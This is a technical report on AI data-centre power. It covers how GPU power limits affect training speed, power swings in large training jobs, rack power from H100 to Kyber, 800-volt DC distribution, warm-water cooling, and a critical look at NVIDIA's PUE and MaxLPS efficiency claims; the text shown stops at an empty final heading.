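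The ratio was above 1 for every job, so speed always fell by a smaller percentage than GPU power. The median was 1.27 for dense models (which use all their parameters for every token), 1.43 for pretraining mixture-of-experts models and 2.10 for fine-tuning them. On a GPU that draws 700 watts, a 70-watt cut would therefore reduce training speed by about 7.9% for dense models, 7.0% for mixture-of-experts pretraining and 4.8% for mixture-of-experts fine-tuning. That is roughly 0.11%, 0.10% and 0.07% per watt.

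The differences arise because a capped H200 slows its arithmetic units but leaves its memory at almost full speed, so a job that spends much of its time waiting for memory slows down less. Mixture-of-experts models use memory more heavily relative to their arithmetic.

Capping GPU power doesn't always make the whole server more efficient, because the other components keep drawing power while the job takes longer. For the server to use less energy per job, the percentage cut in GPU power divided by the percentage loss in speed has to exceed the server's total power divided by the power of its GPUs. If each GPU draws 700 watts and the other components draw 250 watts per GPU, the threshold is 950 ÷ 700, or 1.36. The median dense job is below this threshold, and the median mixture-of-experts pretraining job is just above it.

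Those averages include very low power limits, however, and cutting the first few watts should reduce speed the least. The efficiency settings that NVIDIA's engineers tested on H100s reduced speed much less per watt saved, although those tests used different applications and adjusted more than a power limit.

In Meta's measurements on the GB200, memory bandwidth stayed constant as Ardestani and colleagues lowered the power limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000, then fell by 15% at 800. Matrix multiplications in FP8 were insensitive to the limit if they did fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte of input. For two *n* × *n* matrices, this means *n* below about 1,500, because multiplying them takes 2*n*³ operations on 2*n*² bytes. Larger multiplications slowed down, but by a smaller percentage than the power fell. In Meta's simulations of pretraining, a limit of 80% gave the most computation for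 a fixed cluster power budget.

### When thousands of GPUs work in step

Power swings widely and rapidly around its average during training. In each training step, every GPU works on its own share of the data or the model, and then the GPUs exchange results before any of them can continue. They all draw high power while computing and much less while communicating. An H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a rack power supply to deal with these swings. A job on 50,000 GPUs might suddenly drop from 35 megawatts to 7.

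Newkirk and colleagues estimate a smaller swing of about 24 megawatts for 80,000 GPUs, or 300 watts per GPU instead of 560. Their estimate comes from measurements of whole servers, whose other components draw steadier power. They also estimate that the swing takes 20 milliseconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) puts the minimum for a whole facility at roughly 50 milliseconds, because each power supply holds its input current steady for one or two cycles of the mains.

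Compute-heavy phases take up 55% to 80% of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). If the GPUs drop to 20% of peak power for the rest of the cycle, they average between 64% and 84% of peak. This helps explain why their average draw in training is well below their rated power, although the electrical supply still has to handle the peaks.

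A grid must balance supply and demand from moment to moment, and regular swings in demand are particularly troublesome because they can resonate with generators and other equipment. The American utility Dominion recorded a data centre load that rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds, which at first looked like a stability problem on the grid. Southern Company, another utility, limits such oscillations to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, and to 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 hertz. If the 50,000-GPU job's 28-megawatt swing repeated every 2.5 seconds, or at 0.4 hertz, its main sine wave would have an amplitude of about 10 to 18 megawatts, which would probably exceed the 10-megawatt limit without smoothing.

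On-site generators have the same difficulty, because gas turbines can't follow such fast changes on their own. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists three remedies: software that adds or adjusts work, GPU firmware that slows changes in power and sets a minimum draw, and batteries or capacitors in the racks.

Filler work and minimum power draws are easy to add, but they waste energy. For example, if a job's GPUs run at full power for 70% of each cycle and at 20% of full power for the rest, they average 76%. Raising the low phase to 60% would halve the swing but increase the average to 88%. The job would then use 16% more GPU energy, and its achieved FLOP per joule would fall by 14%.

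Storing energy in the rack avoids most of this waste, and NVIDIA builds capacitors into the Vera Rubin rack to do so. For the same 2.5-second cycle, 72 Rubin GPUs at the lower power setting would need about 54 kilojoules of storage, or only 15 watt-hours, to keep the load constant. Keeping it constant through a 30-second pause, perhaps to save the state of the training run, would require about 600 watt-hours. The EasyRider design instead lets the rack's draw from the grid change gradually over tens of seconds.

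### NVIDIA's larger efficiency claims

NVIDIA projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter model will take one-fourth as many Rubin GPUs as GB200s, which would mean 2.1 to 2.7 times as much training per GPU watt. For its eight-GPU servers, NVIDIA projects that training DeepSeek-R1 will take one-fourth as many Rubin GPUs as B200s, or 1.7 to 2.2 times as much training per GPU watt.

The MLPerf results don't yet support the projected fourfold gain over the GB200. Rubin was 1.9 times as fast as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, so the GB300 would have to be about twice as fast as the GB200. The GB300's dense peak is the same as the GB200's in FP8 and 1.5 times as high in 4-bit arithmetic. Those ratios would make Rubin 1.9 to 2.9 times as fast as a GB200, or 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast per rated watt at Rubin's lower power setting. A 10-trillion-parameter model could benefit more from Rubin's faster memory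 and links, so the projection may still be right for that case.

The largest claimed efficiency gains are for inference. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 when NVIDIA ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on recorded coding sessions. It also reported that the GB300 was up to 15 times as efficient as Hopper. Multiplying the two figures would make Rubin 450 times as efficient as Hopper, though the two maximums may not occur at the same response speed. Rated computation per watt rose by a factor of at most 14 from Hopper to Rubin, even with the change from BF16 to NVFP4, so it can't alone explain gains of this size.

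*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) compares the Vera Rubin and GB300 systems running the model Kimi K3 at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user. The Rubin system produced 410 tokens per second per kilowatt and the GB300 system 37, an 11-fold difference. But the Rubin system was handling 1,024 requests at once on 32 GPUs, or 32 per GPU, while the GB300 system was handling one per GPU.

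At one request per GPU, the GB300 does little arithmetic for each weight it reads from memory. If slower responses were acceptable, it could process more requests together, which would narrow the gap. Training has no response-time requirement and processes very large numbers of tokens in every step, so both chips already reuse each weight many times.

The Rubin power figure in that comparison appears to be a share of the rack's rating and not a meter reading, because 100.89 kilowatts for 32 GPUs is exactly 32/72 of the 227-kilowatt rating for a full rack at Max-P. The GB300 figure works out to 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, which is below the 1.4-kilowatt rating of the chip alone, without the rest of the rack. If NVIDIA had used the full rack rating for both systems, Rubin's advantage would have been larger, but the comparison would still be of serving users at a fixed speed.

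## From 40-kilowatt racks to 600-kilowatt designs

A rack of air-cooled H100 servers has a rated power of about 40 kilowatts. A GB200 NVL72 takes about 130 kilowatts and a Vera Rubin NVL72 takes 180 to 227. In 2025 NVIDIA announced a rack called Kyber that would take about 600 kilowatts. Higher power ratings for each GPU explain part of the rise, but NVIDIA also more than doubled the number of GPUs in a rack, because the copper cables that connect them at full speed reach only a metre or two.

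### Rack power by generation

| Rack | GPUs | Rack power | Power per GPU | Source of the rack figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four air-cooled H100 servers | 32 | 41 kW | 1.3 kW | Server rating, in Newkirk and colleagues |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120–140 kW | 1.7–1.9 kW | Analysts (Chu and colleagues) |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 120–140 kW | 1.7–1.9 kW | Analysts (Chu and colleagues) |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, lower setting | 72 | 180 kW | 2.5 kW | Analysts (Chu and colleagues) |
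| Vera Rubin NVL72, higher setting | 72 | 220–227 kW | 3.1–3.2 kW | Analysts (220), NVIDIA (227) |
| Kyber, as announced in 2025 | 144 | about 600 kW | 4.2 kW | NVIDIA's chief executive, in Walton |

The H100 figure assumes four eight-GPU servers at 10.2 kilowatts each. It agrees with NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, which reports a 3.4-fold increase in rack power density from Hopper to Blackwell. Server makers often quote 132 kilowatts for the GB200 rack, and dividing that by 3.4 gives 39 kilowatts.

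Chu and colleagues give the same range for the GB200 and GB300 racks, although each GPU in the GB300 is rated 200 watts higher, which adds 14 kilowatts per rack. So the GB300 rack is probably near the top of the range.

NVIDIA's roadmap gives larger numbers for the most power that rack power equipment can supply, which are easy to mistake for the power a rack uses. *800 VDC Architecture*, an NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, lists 145 kilowatts for the first generation of this equipment, 330 for the one that arrived with Vera Rubin, and 570 for the next. The Vera Rubin rack has four 110-kilowatt power shelves, one of them a spare, so the other three can deliver 330 kilowatts. Treating that as the rack's consumption would overstate it by at least 45%.

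### Inside a GB200 rack

The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack have a combined rating of 86 kilowatts, about two-thirds of the total.

| Part of the rack | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs at 1.2 kW | 86 kW | 65% |
| 36 Grace CPUs at 0.3 kW | 11 kW | 8% |
| Network cards and voltage conversion on the compute boards | about 11 kW | 8% |
| NVLink switches, fans, storage, management and power-shelf losses | about 24 kW | 18% |
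| Whole rack | 132 kW | |

The third row comes from Chu and colleagues, who put each compute board at about 3,000 watts, 300 more than the 2,700-watt superchip on it. The last row is the rest of the 132 kilowatts. It covers 18 switch chips, which pass data between the GPUs, and the power lost when the shelves convert alternating current (AC) from the building to direct current (DC). A 3% loss would be about 4 kilowatts. The split between the last two rows is approximate because the 3,000 watts is a round number that also covers GB300 boards.

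### Why the GPUs sit so close together

GPUs that share a large model exchange results throughout each training step, and in a mixture-of-experts model each token may need parameters stored on several GPUs. NVLink carries this traffic quickly, but only between GPUs connected to the same switches. Data moving between racks has to use an ordinary network, which is about eight times slower according to *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026).

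The standard NVLink group grew from the eight GPUs in one Hopper server to the 72 in a Blackwell rack. Copper cables connect the GPUs in the rack, and copper loses more of a signal as the data rate rises. At high frequencies, the current concentrates near the surface of the wire, where it meets more resistance, and the insulation absorbs some of the signal. In the Vera Rubin rack, 5,000 cables totalling just over two miles link the GPUs to their switches (NVIDIA), so the average cable is about 65 centimetres long.

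Optical fibre reaches much further, but it needs a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. Chu and colleagues put an 800-gigabit transceiver at 16 to 17 watts. A GB200's NVLink connection carries 7.2 terabits per second in each direction, which would take nine transceivers at the GPU and nine at the switch:

18 transceivers × 16.5 W × 72 GPUs ≈ 21 kW per rack

Rubin's links are twice as fast, so optics would need about 43 kilowatts. A copper cable itself needs no power supply and costs much less than a pair of transceivers. A newer kind of optics, built into the same package as the switch chip, could cut transceiver power by about 70%, according to Chu and colleagues, but a Rubin rack's optics would still need about 13 kilowatts.

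NVIDIA calls the result a "performance-density trap", in which a larger NVLink group needs more GPUs within reach of the same cables, and so more power in the same space. With Rubin, it doubled the bandwidth without adding cables by sending signals in both directions at once over each pair of wires. Each end subtracts its own outgoing signal from what it receives. Keeping the older method would have required about 10,000 cables, and the 5,000 in Blackwell racks had already caused reliability problems.

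NVIDIA offered a less dense version of the GB200 system, with the 72 GPUs spread over two racks, for customers whose buildings couldn't power or cool the single-rack version. It sells the Vera Rubin NVL72 only as a single rack.

### Thousands of amperes

Inside the rack, power shelves feed a vertical copper bar, called a busbar, at about 54 volts, and the server and switch trays draw power from it. Because current equals power divided by voltage, the busbar has to carry about 2,400 amperes at 132 kilowatts and would have to carry about 11,000 at 600 kilowatts.

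Some of the power turns into heat in the copper:

resistive loss = current² × resistance

The table assumes that the busbar has a resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm, which is realistic for a large one, and that all the current travels its full length. In a real rack the loss is smaller, because the trays draw current along the way.

| Rack power | Voltage | Current | Loss in the busbar |
|---|---|---|---|
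| 132 kW | 54 V | 2,400 A | 120 W |
| 227 kW | 54 V | 4,200 A | 350 W |
| 600 kW | 54 V | 11,100 A | 2,500 W |
| 600 kW | 800 V | 750 A | 11 W |

Raising the voltage from 54 to 800 cuts the current by a factor of 15 and the loss by a factor of about 220. Bontigui and colleagues get a factor of 278 for the loss because they start from 48 volts. Even the 2,500-watt loss is only 0.4% of the rack's power. The larger problems are the heat in the busbar and the copper needed to keep its resistance that low. Chu and colleagues report that the busbar's rating rose from 2,900 amperes in the Blackwell racks to more than 5,000 in Vera Rubin, which needs liquid cooling for the busbar as well as the chips.

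The same rule applies inside the trays. A Rubin compute board draws 4,800 watts, so NVIDIA supplies it at 50 volts instead of the 12 volts it used for Blackwell boards. Supplying 4,800 watts at 12 volts would require 400 amperes and lose 17 times as much power in the same conductors as at 50 volts.

In a May 2025 post, NVIDIA argued that 54-volt distribution begins to reach its physical limits above 200 kilowatts. A one-megawatt rack would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar, and its power shelves would take up to 64U, more than a full rack holds. (One U is 44 millimetres of height.) One gigawatt of these racks would need up to 200,000 kilograms of copper busbar. The post originally gave this figure as half a million tons, about 2,500 times too much, and a copy of that version is still on NVIDIA's developer forum.

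The space argument has weakened since then. Vera Rubin's shelves supply 110 kilowatts in 3U, so a megawatt would need about 27U, not counting spares. Huntington and Tu plan for up to 570 kilowatts in one rack at 54 volts, using liquid-cooled shelves. This is nearly as much as NVIDIA announced for Kyber, so 54 volts seems to remain possible well past the point where it becomes awkward and expensive.

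The capacitors in Vera Rubin's shelves store 400 joules per GPU, or 29 kilojoules per rack. That is about half of the 54 kilojoules needed to level out a 2.5-second training cycle at the lower power setting.

### Direct current at 800 volts

In most AI data centres, electricity passes through several conversions on its way to a GPU:

1. A transformer reduces the incoming supply, perhaps 35,000 volts AC, to 415 or 480 volts AC.
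2. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) converts it to DC, which can charge batteries, and back to AC.
3. Power shelves in the rack convert it to 54 volts DC.
4. Converters in the trays reduce it to 12 volts, and then to about 1 volt beside the chip.

In a building designed for 800 volts DC, large rectifiers would convert the incoming supply directly to 800 volts and send that to every rack. This would remove the AC-to-DC conversion in the rack. It would also remove the UPS's two conversions, because batteries can connect to the DC supply. For Kyber, NVIDIA has described a converter next to the GPU that goes from 800 volts to 12 in one stage and takes up 26% less area than a multi-stage design. Bontigui and colleagues expect Kyber to convert to about 50 volts first, which would lose part of that simplification.

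NVIDIA claims that changing to 800 volts improves end-to-end efficiency by up to 5%. Bontigui and colleagues also estimate about 5%, or more than 50 megawatts at a site with one gigawatt of IT equipment. By their figures, about half of this comes from removing the UPS, which loses 2% to 3%. But Google and Meta removed central UPSs from their AC data centres years ago by putting batteries in the racks. An operator that has already done this would gain less from the change.

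Higher voltage also allows thinner cables between the power room and the racks. Each of the three conductors in a three-phase 415-volt supply delivers about 240 watts per ampere, while each of the two in an 800-volt DC supply delivers 400, or 67% more. NVIDIA put the gain at 85% in a May 2025 post and 157% in an October post, without showing either calculation. Either gain would save copper, but would not by itself show a similar saving in electricity.

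Vera Rubin still uses an AC supply by default, with 800 volts as an option. The first 800-volt product is a separate power rack in the same row as the compute racks. It takes AC from the building and supplies about 660 kilowatts at 800 volts. Huntington and Tu scheduled its production for the third quarter of 2026. TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026) reports that the market research firm TrendForce also describes the power rack as optional and expects wider use with Rubin Ultra.

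This option probably saves little electricity. The Vera Rubin rack still distributes power internally at 54 volts, so it needs shelves to step the 800 volts down again, and the building keeps its transformers and, in most cases, its UPS. Operators mainly get space for backup batteries and some experience with the new voltage. Bontigui and colleagues estimate the additional cost at $400,000 to $500,000 per megawatt, a little over 1% of Epoch AI's figure for the total capital cost.

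The larger savings depend on later equipment. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes the next step as a unit that supplies up to 2 megawatts to a whole row of racks, due in 2027. New buildings would later use equipment that converts the grid supply to 800 volts in one step. Bontigui and colleagues expect the first sites with DC distribution throughout the building in 2029.

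### Liquid cooling and warm water

Air is a poor way to remove the heat from a dense rack. The flow a rack needs depends on how much heat a given volume of coolant can carry:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity per volume × temperature rise)

If the air or water cooling a rack warms by 15°C as it passes through, a 40-kilowatt H100 rack needs about 2.2 cubic metres of air per second, which fans can deliver. A 132-kilowatt rack would need 7.3 cubic metres of air per second but only 2.1 litres of water per second, because water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air.

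In direct liquid cooling, pipes carry coolant from the cold plates on the chips to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's water loop. One unit serves about ten GB200 racks, according to Chu and colleagues. Liquid removes about 85% of the heat from those racks' compute trays, and air removes the rest. If the same split applied to the whole rack, air would have to remove 20 kilowatts, half as much as from an entire H100 rack. Vera Rubin's compute trays use only liquid cooling and have no fans.

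The Vera Rubin rack uses 45°C coolant. To provide it, the building in NVIDIA's reference layout supplies water at 41°C. In many climates, dry coolers (large outdoor radiators with fans) can cool water to that temperature without refrigeration, which saves energy and lowers the site's PUE.

Warm coolant has to flow faster because it can absorb less heat before it gets too hot. Chu and colleagues believe the coolant can leave the rack at up to 65°C. To reach that temperature in a 227-kilowatt rack, it would have to flow at about 1.4 litres per second if it enters at 25°C, or 2.7 litres per second if it enters at 45°C, assuming it behaves like water. NVIDIA widened the connectors and redesigned the pipework to carry more coolant without raising the pressure.

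Warm-water cooling is also less new than NVIDIA's announcement suggested. Blackwell racks can already take water above 40°C, and Lenovo and HPE were promoting 45°C systems by early 2025. Most operators still design for water at 20°C to 30°C, and many keep their chillers because they may have to cool other equipment in the same hall.

### What density does for efficiency

Putting GPUs closer together does not reduce the energy they use for arithmetic, though it could save power in the equipment around them. The rated power of that other equipment has instead risen, from about 575 watts per GPU in an H100 server to 630 in a GB200 rack and 850 in a Vera Rubin rack at the higher setting. The GPUs' share of total rated power still grew, from 55% to 65% and then 73%, because their own ratings rose faster.

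Copper links save power only compared with a 72-GPU group that uses optics, because the eight GPUs in a Hopper server already communicated over copper.

The strongest argument for density is that GPUs spend less time waiting in a larger NVLink group, which would raise utilisation. NVIDIA's MLPerf results for Llama 3.1 405B don't show higher utilisation, because the GB200 was 2.2 times as fast as Hopper but had 2.5 times the peak rate. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, though, and mixture-of-experts models should benefit more because they exchange more data between GPUs. Ardestani and colleagues attribute part of the GB200's gain at Meta to the larger NVLink group, but it is hard to judge how large a part.

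Liquid cooling and 800-volt supply also save energy in less dense racks, but at 40 kilowatts per rack, air cooling and 54-volt supply work well enough that few operators would pay to switch.

Density also makes racks harder to build and maintain. A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes and has 1.3 million components. Assembling a Blackwell compute tray took nearly two hours, partly because workers could easily damage the cables inside it. For Rubin, NVIDIA replaced those cables with circuit boards and plug-in modules, and says assembly now takes five minutes. The boards need more expensive materials because high-speed signals fade faster in a circuit board than in a cable.

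### Kyber

Kyber takes the same approach further. Its compute blades stand upright side by side, with up to 18 in each chassis. They plug into one side of a circuit board called a midplane, and the NVLink switches plug into the other (NVIDIA). The midplane replaces the cables between the blades and the switches.

NVIDIA planned to ship the Kyber rack in the second half of 2027 as the NVL576. It now describes Kyber, which will appear first with Rubin Ultra, as a rack of 144 GPUs, counting packages instead of dies. NVIDIA now uses the name NVL576 for a different product, which joins eight ordinary racks of 72 GPUs each with optical links. That design would make the NVLink group eight times as large without making any rack denser.

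The midplane is the hardest part to make. Connecting 144 GPUs with copper cables instead would take more than 20,000 cables and add over 30% to the weight. 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the midplane as a 78-layer board made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, with copper lines no more than 25 microns wide. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, reports that SemiAnalysis blames this board for Kyber's reported delay to 2028 and that NVIDIA has denied the delay.

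SemiAnalysis also reported in July 2026 that NVIDIA had dropped a stopgap design that placed two ordinary racks back to back, after cloud companies objected to its unusual layout and maintenance needs. The firm thinks the optical NVL576 could also be late or limited to small volumes. If the firm is right about all three, most Rubin Ultra GPUs will go into racks of 72.

The 600-kilowatt figure is also out of date if NVIDIA has cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra. Halving it would give too low an estimate, because each package and its share of the rack would then have less power than a Rubin GPU alone can draw. The Vera Rubin rack is a better guide. It takes 3.15 kilowatts per GPU at its higher setting, and at that rate 144 GPUs would need about 450 kilowatts. Bontigui and colleagues put Kyber with Rubin Ultra at nearly 660 kilowatts in May 2026, but that was before SemiAnalysis reported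 in July that only the two-die version remained. At 450 kilowatts, the rack would be within the 570 kilowatts that NVIDIA plans to supply at 54 volts, although NVIDIA has designed Kyber for 800 volts.

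## Power lost or left idle between the site meter and the accelerators

In a data centre built around GB200 racks, the GPUs use only about 40% of the site's power at full load. Other server parts, networks, cooling and electrical losses take the rest. Operators also leave power idle because they traditionally reserve enough for every rack to run at full power at once. NVIDIA says reclaiming this idle power, along with more efficient cooling, lets a site hold up to 40% more GPUs. This is plausible for inference, but training leaves much less power to reclaim. On Meta's GB200 cluster, setting a lower fixed power limit for every GPU raised total training speed by about 10%, and adjusting the limits while jobs ran added only about 2%.

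### From GPU power to site power

To estimate the power a GB200 site needs, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of its GPUs by three overhead factors:

site power = GPU power × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = GPU power × 2.44

Epoch AI calculated the 1.53 from NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200 NVL72. It accounts for the power used by everything else in the rack, such as CPUs and NVLink switches, and matches the ratio of a 132-kilowatt rack to its 86 kilowatts of GPUs. The 1.14 comes from NVIDIA's reference design for a SuperPOD, a cluster of these racks, and accounts for the switches between servers, management machines and other IT equipment. The 1.4 is peak PUE.

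For a GPU rated at 1,200 watts, the power divides up as follows:

| Where the power goes | Watts per GPU | Share of site power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1,200 | 41% |
| Rest of the server | 636 | 22% |
| Other IT equipment | 257 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 837 | 29% |
| Whole site | 2,930 | |

A 100-megawatt site could hold about 34,000 GB200 GPUs at 2.93 kilowatts each. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. The estimate rounds the multiplier from chip power to site power up to 2.5 and applies it to the chips' combined rated power of about 12 gigawatts.

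The multiplier can overstate how much site power a saving at the chip would bring. Lowering each GPU's power limit by 240 watts would save roughly 340 watts of site power per GPU, which is the 240 plus the cooling and losses that go with it. The multiplier gives about 590 watts because it also scales down the power of the CPUs, switches and network cards, which would draw about as much as before.

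### Peak and average PUE

Epoch AI's peak PUE is the average of two estimates. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data centres, gives 1.44 for sites larger than 30 megawatts, and SemiAnalysis gives 1.35 for AI data centres with several types of NVIDIA chip. Individual sites can differ a lot, partly because some chillers are up to twice as efficient as others.

The annual average PUE would be too low to use for sizing a grid connection. Suppose a site has a steady IT load of 100 megawatts, and its cooling and losses take 40 megawatts during the hottest tenth of the year and 15 megawatts the rest of the time. Its average PUE is 1.175, but its peak PUE is 1.4, so it needs a 140-megawatt connection. An operator who divided 140 by 1.175 would install 119 megawatts of IT equipment and run short of power on hot days. With 100 megawatts installed, 25 megawatts of the connection are idle for nine-tenths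 of the year.

Meta plans for much lower peak overhead than Epoch AI does. Its cluster of 83,000 GB200s draws from main switchboards rated at about 3 megawatts each, of which Ardestani and colleagues allotted 2.7 megawatts to IT equipment and 0.3 to cooling. The ratio of the total to the IT share is 1.11, but this leaves out losses before the switchboard and power used by the fans that cool the liquid beside each rack. The ratio was also slightly optimistic, since cooling on one switchboard exceeded the planned level for short periods in the summer of 2025.

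The 150 megawatts that Meta gives for this data centre seems to count only IT power, because the site has 60 of these switchboards and Meta traditionally assumed 2.5 megawatts of IT load on each. At the full 3 megawatts each, the switchboards could carry 180 megawatts, or about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. That is 2.3 times the 960 watts Meta originally allowed each GPU, so Epoch AI's 2.44 looks reasonable as a multiple of the power limit an operator sets. But 2.2 kilowatts is only 1.8 times the chip's 1,200-watt rating.

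### NVIDIA's lower PUE figures

NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell systems, where air cools about 20% of capacity, and 1.1 for Vera Rubin, which is entirely liquid-cooled with water entering at 45°C. If Epoch AI's other two factors are unchanged, the overall multiplier would fall from 2.44 to 2.18 at a PUE of 1.25 and to 1.92 at 1.1.

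NVIDIA doesn't specify whether these are peak or average figures, and for Rubin the difference depends heavily on the climate. In a cool climate such as Ireland's, outdoor air can do nearly all the cooling, and a site may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year. A site in Arizona may need extra cooling for much of the year, and NVIDIA expects it to need chillers in the hottest conditions. Every site also has a separate, colder air loop for support equipment. A PUE of 1.1 could therefore be close to the peak in Ireland but well below it in Arizona. If the peak were 1.25 rather than 1.1, the same connection would support 12% fewer GPUs.

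### Reserving power for the worst case

Under static provisioning, an operator gives each rack a fixed allocation equal to the most it could draw. Total draw then can't exceed the supply, but other racks can't use whatever part of its allocation a rack leaves idle.

NVIDIA illustrates this with a 540-kilowatt site where static provisioning leaves 170 kilowatts unused. These figures are consistent with four GB300 racks that are each allocated 135 kilowatts but draw an average of 92.5. A fifth rack with the same draw would bring the total to 463 kilowatts, well within the supply, but static provisioning has already allocated all 540 kilowatts to the first four.

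NVIDIA's figures give only a rough idea of how much of a site's power is lost or left idle before it reaches the accelerators. Its breakdown of a 100-megawatt site leaves 60 megawatts for AI work. Facility overhead takes 20 megawatts, which corresponds to a PUE of 1.25, NVIDIA's figure for Blackwell. Losses in the racks take 10, and another 10 are unavailable for AI work because of failures, restarts and checkpointing (saving a run's progress). The remaining 60% is close to the 63% that whole servers receive in Epoch AI's calculation, so it probably includes much more than the GPUs' power.

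NVIDIA executive Charlie Boyle used the same percentage for something different. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia goes after AI factory efficiency with Vera Rubin's power-first design* (2026), which came from sponsored coverage, he said that a data centre with a gigawatt of provisioned power probably uses only 600 megawatts. Software could put much of the other 400 megawatts to work if they are idle, but it can recover very little if cooling and conversion losses are consuming most of them.

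Operators also don't have to reserve a rack's theoretical maximum power. If every component in one of Meta's 36-GPU racks drew its full power at once, the rack would take 72 kilowatts. Meta assumed typical utilisation for each component, then subtracted roughly 10% because the components seldom peak together, and reserved 49 kilowatts. That allocation is still static, but 32% smaller. NVIDIA's savings would be lower for an operator that already plans this way.

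### Max-P, Max-Q and MaxLPS

Max-P and Max-Q are fixed settings for each GPU, so an operator can use either with static provisioning. MaxLPS is NVIDIA's scheme for managing power across a whole site. LPS stands for "land, power, shell", the three things that limit the size of a data centre. The shell is the building and its equipment. MaxLPS combines 45°C cooling, settings suited to each kind of work, and Dynamic Power Software, which moves unused power between GPUs.

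This software reads the power draw of GPUs and racks, looks for allocated power that isn't being used, and sends each GPU a new limit through the management chip in its server. In a sample log in NVIDIA's *Inference power pilot*, a GPU drawing 843 watts gets a limit of 985 watts, and one drawing 905 gets 1,035. Each cycle in the log takes about six seconds. NVIDIA leaves millisecond spikes to the hardware and electrical protection.

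NVIDIA claims that Max-Q allows up to 30% more GPUs at a 500-megawatt site, and that MaxLPS allows up to 40% more within a fixed power budget. If both claims start from the same baseline, MaxLPS allows only about 8% more GPUs than Max-Q.

Rack ratings also suggest that most of the 40% gain NVIDIA advertises for MaxLPS comes from running each GPU at lower power, which doesn't require any software to move power around. At Max-P, a Vera Rubin rack is rated at 227 kilowatts, or 3.15 per GPU. With a PUE of 1.1 and no allowance for networks outside the rack, one megawatt would support 288 GPUs. NVIDIA's figure of 400 GPUs per megawatt for MaxLPS is 39% higher, which suggests that Max-P is the baseline for the 40% claim. At Max-Q, with racks at 180 kilowatts, the same calculation gives 364 GPUs, so MaxLPS would add 10%.

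### 40,000 GPUs on 100 megawatts

NVIDIA presented its figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs on 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each, at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. The per-megawatt version of this figure applies to what NVIDIA calls an illustrative inference scenario with a PUE of 1.1, and the company says Rubin testing is still in progress.

Static provisioning with Epoch AI's overhead factors gives a much smaller number:

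- site power per GPU = 1,800 W × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.1 ≈ 3,450 W
- GPUs = 100 MW ÷ 3.45 kW ≈ 29,000

Part of the gap exists because the 1.53 ratio comes from the GB200. A Vera Rubin rack at Max-Q takes 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, which is 1.39 times the GPU's own 1,800 watts. Using 1.39 instead raises the total to about 31,900. The table also shows how much the answer depends on PUE.

| Basis | Server power per GPU | Site power per GPU at PUE 1.1 | GPUs on 100 MW at PUE 1.1 | At PUE 1.25 |
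|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack at Max-P, 227 kW | 3.15 kW | 3.95 kW | 25,300 | 22,300 |
| 1,800 W GPU with the GB200's overhead | 2.75 kW | 3.45 kW | 29,000 | 25,500 |
| Rack at Max-Q, 180 kW | 2.50 kW | 3.14 kW | 31,900 | 28,100 |
| NVIDIA's MaxLPS figure | about 2.0 kW | 2.50 kW | 40,000 | 35,200 |

Every row adds 14% to server power to cover other IT equipment. The 14% figure also comes from the GB200, and Rubin may need more because its network is faster.

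The rest of the gap comes from assuming that the equipment draws less than its rated power on average. At a PUE of 1.1, 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU leaves 2,270 watts for IT equipment. If everything except the GPU drew its full rated power of about 1,050 watts, the GPU would have 1,220 watts left. If all the equipment, including the GPU, drew less in the same proportion, the GPU would have about 1,440 watts. A site can therefore power 40,000 GPUs only if they average roughly 68% to 80% of their lower power setting. NVIDIA's figure may exclude networks outside the racks, which would raise the average to about 1,570 watts, but a real site would still have to power those networks.

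The 40,000 GPUs could not all run at rated power. At 1,800 watts each, they would need 72 of the roughly 91 megawatts available for IT equipment. That would leave 470 watts per GPU for the CPUs, switches, storage, network and conversion losses, less than half of what those parts can draw. At 2,300 watts each, the GPUs alone would need 92 megawatts.

Even so, NVIDIA counts the full peak rate of all 40,000 GPUs at the site, or 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for training in NVFP4. The 31,900 GPUs that the site could power at Max-Q would together peak at 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at most. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach*, Kampman judged NVIDIA's performance figures to be estimates, not measurements.

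A low average isn't necessarily a problem at an inference site. With an average of 1,220 watts, half of the GPUs could run at 1,800 watts while the other half drew about 640. Power demand can vary this much between GPUs because requests arrive unevenly and a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory.

### What NVIDIA has tested

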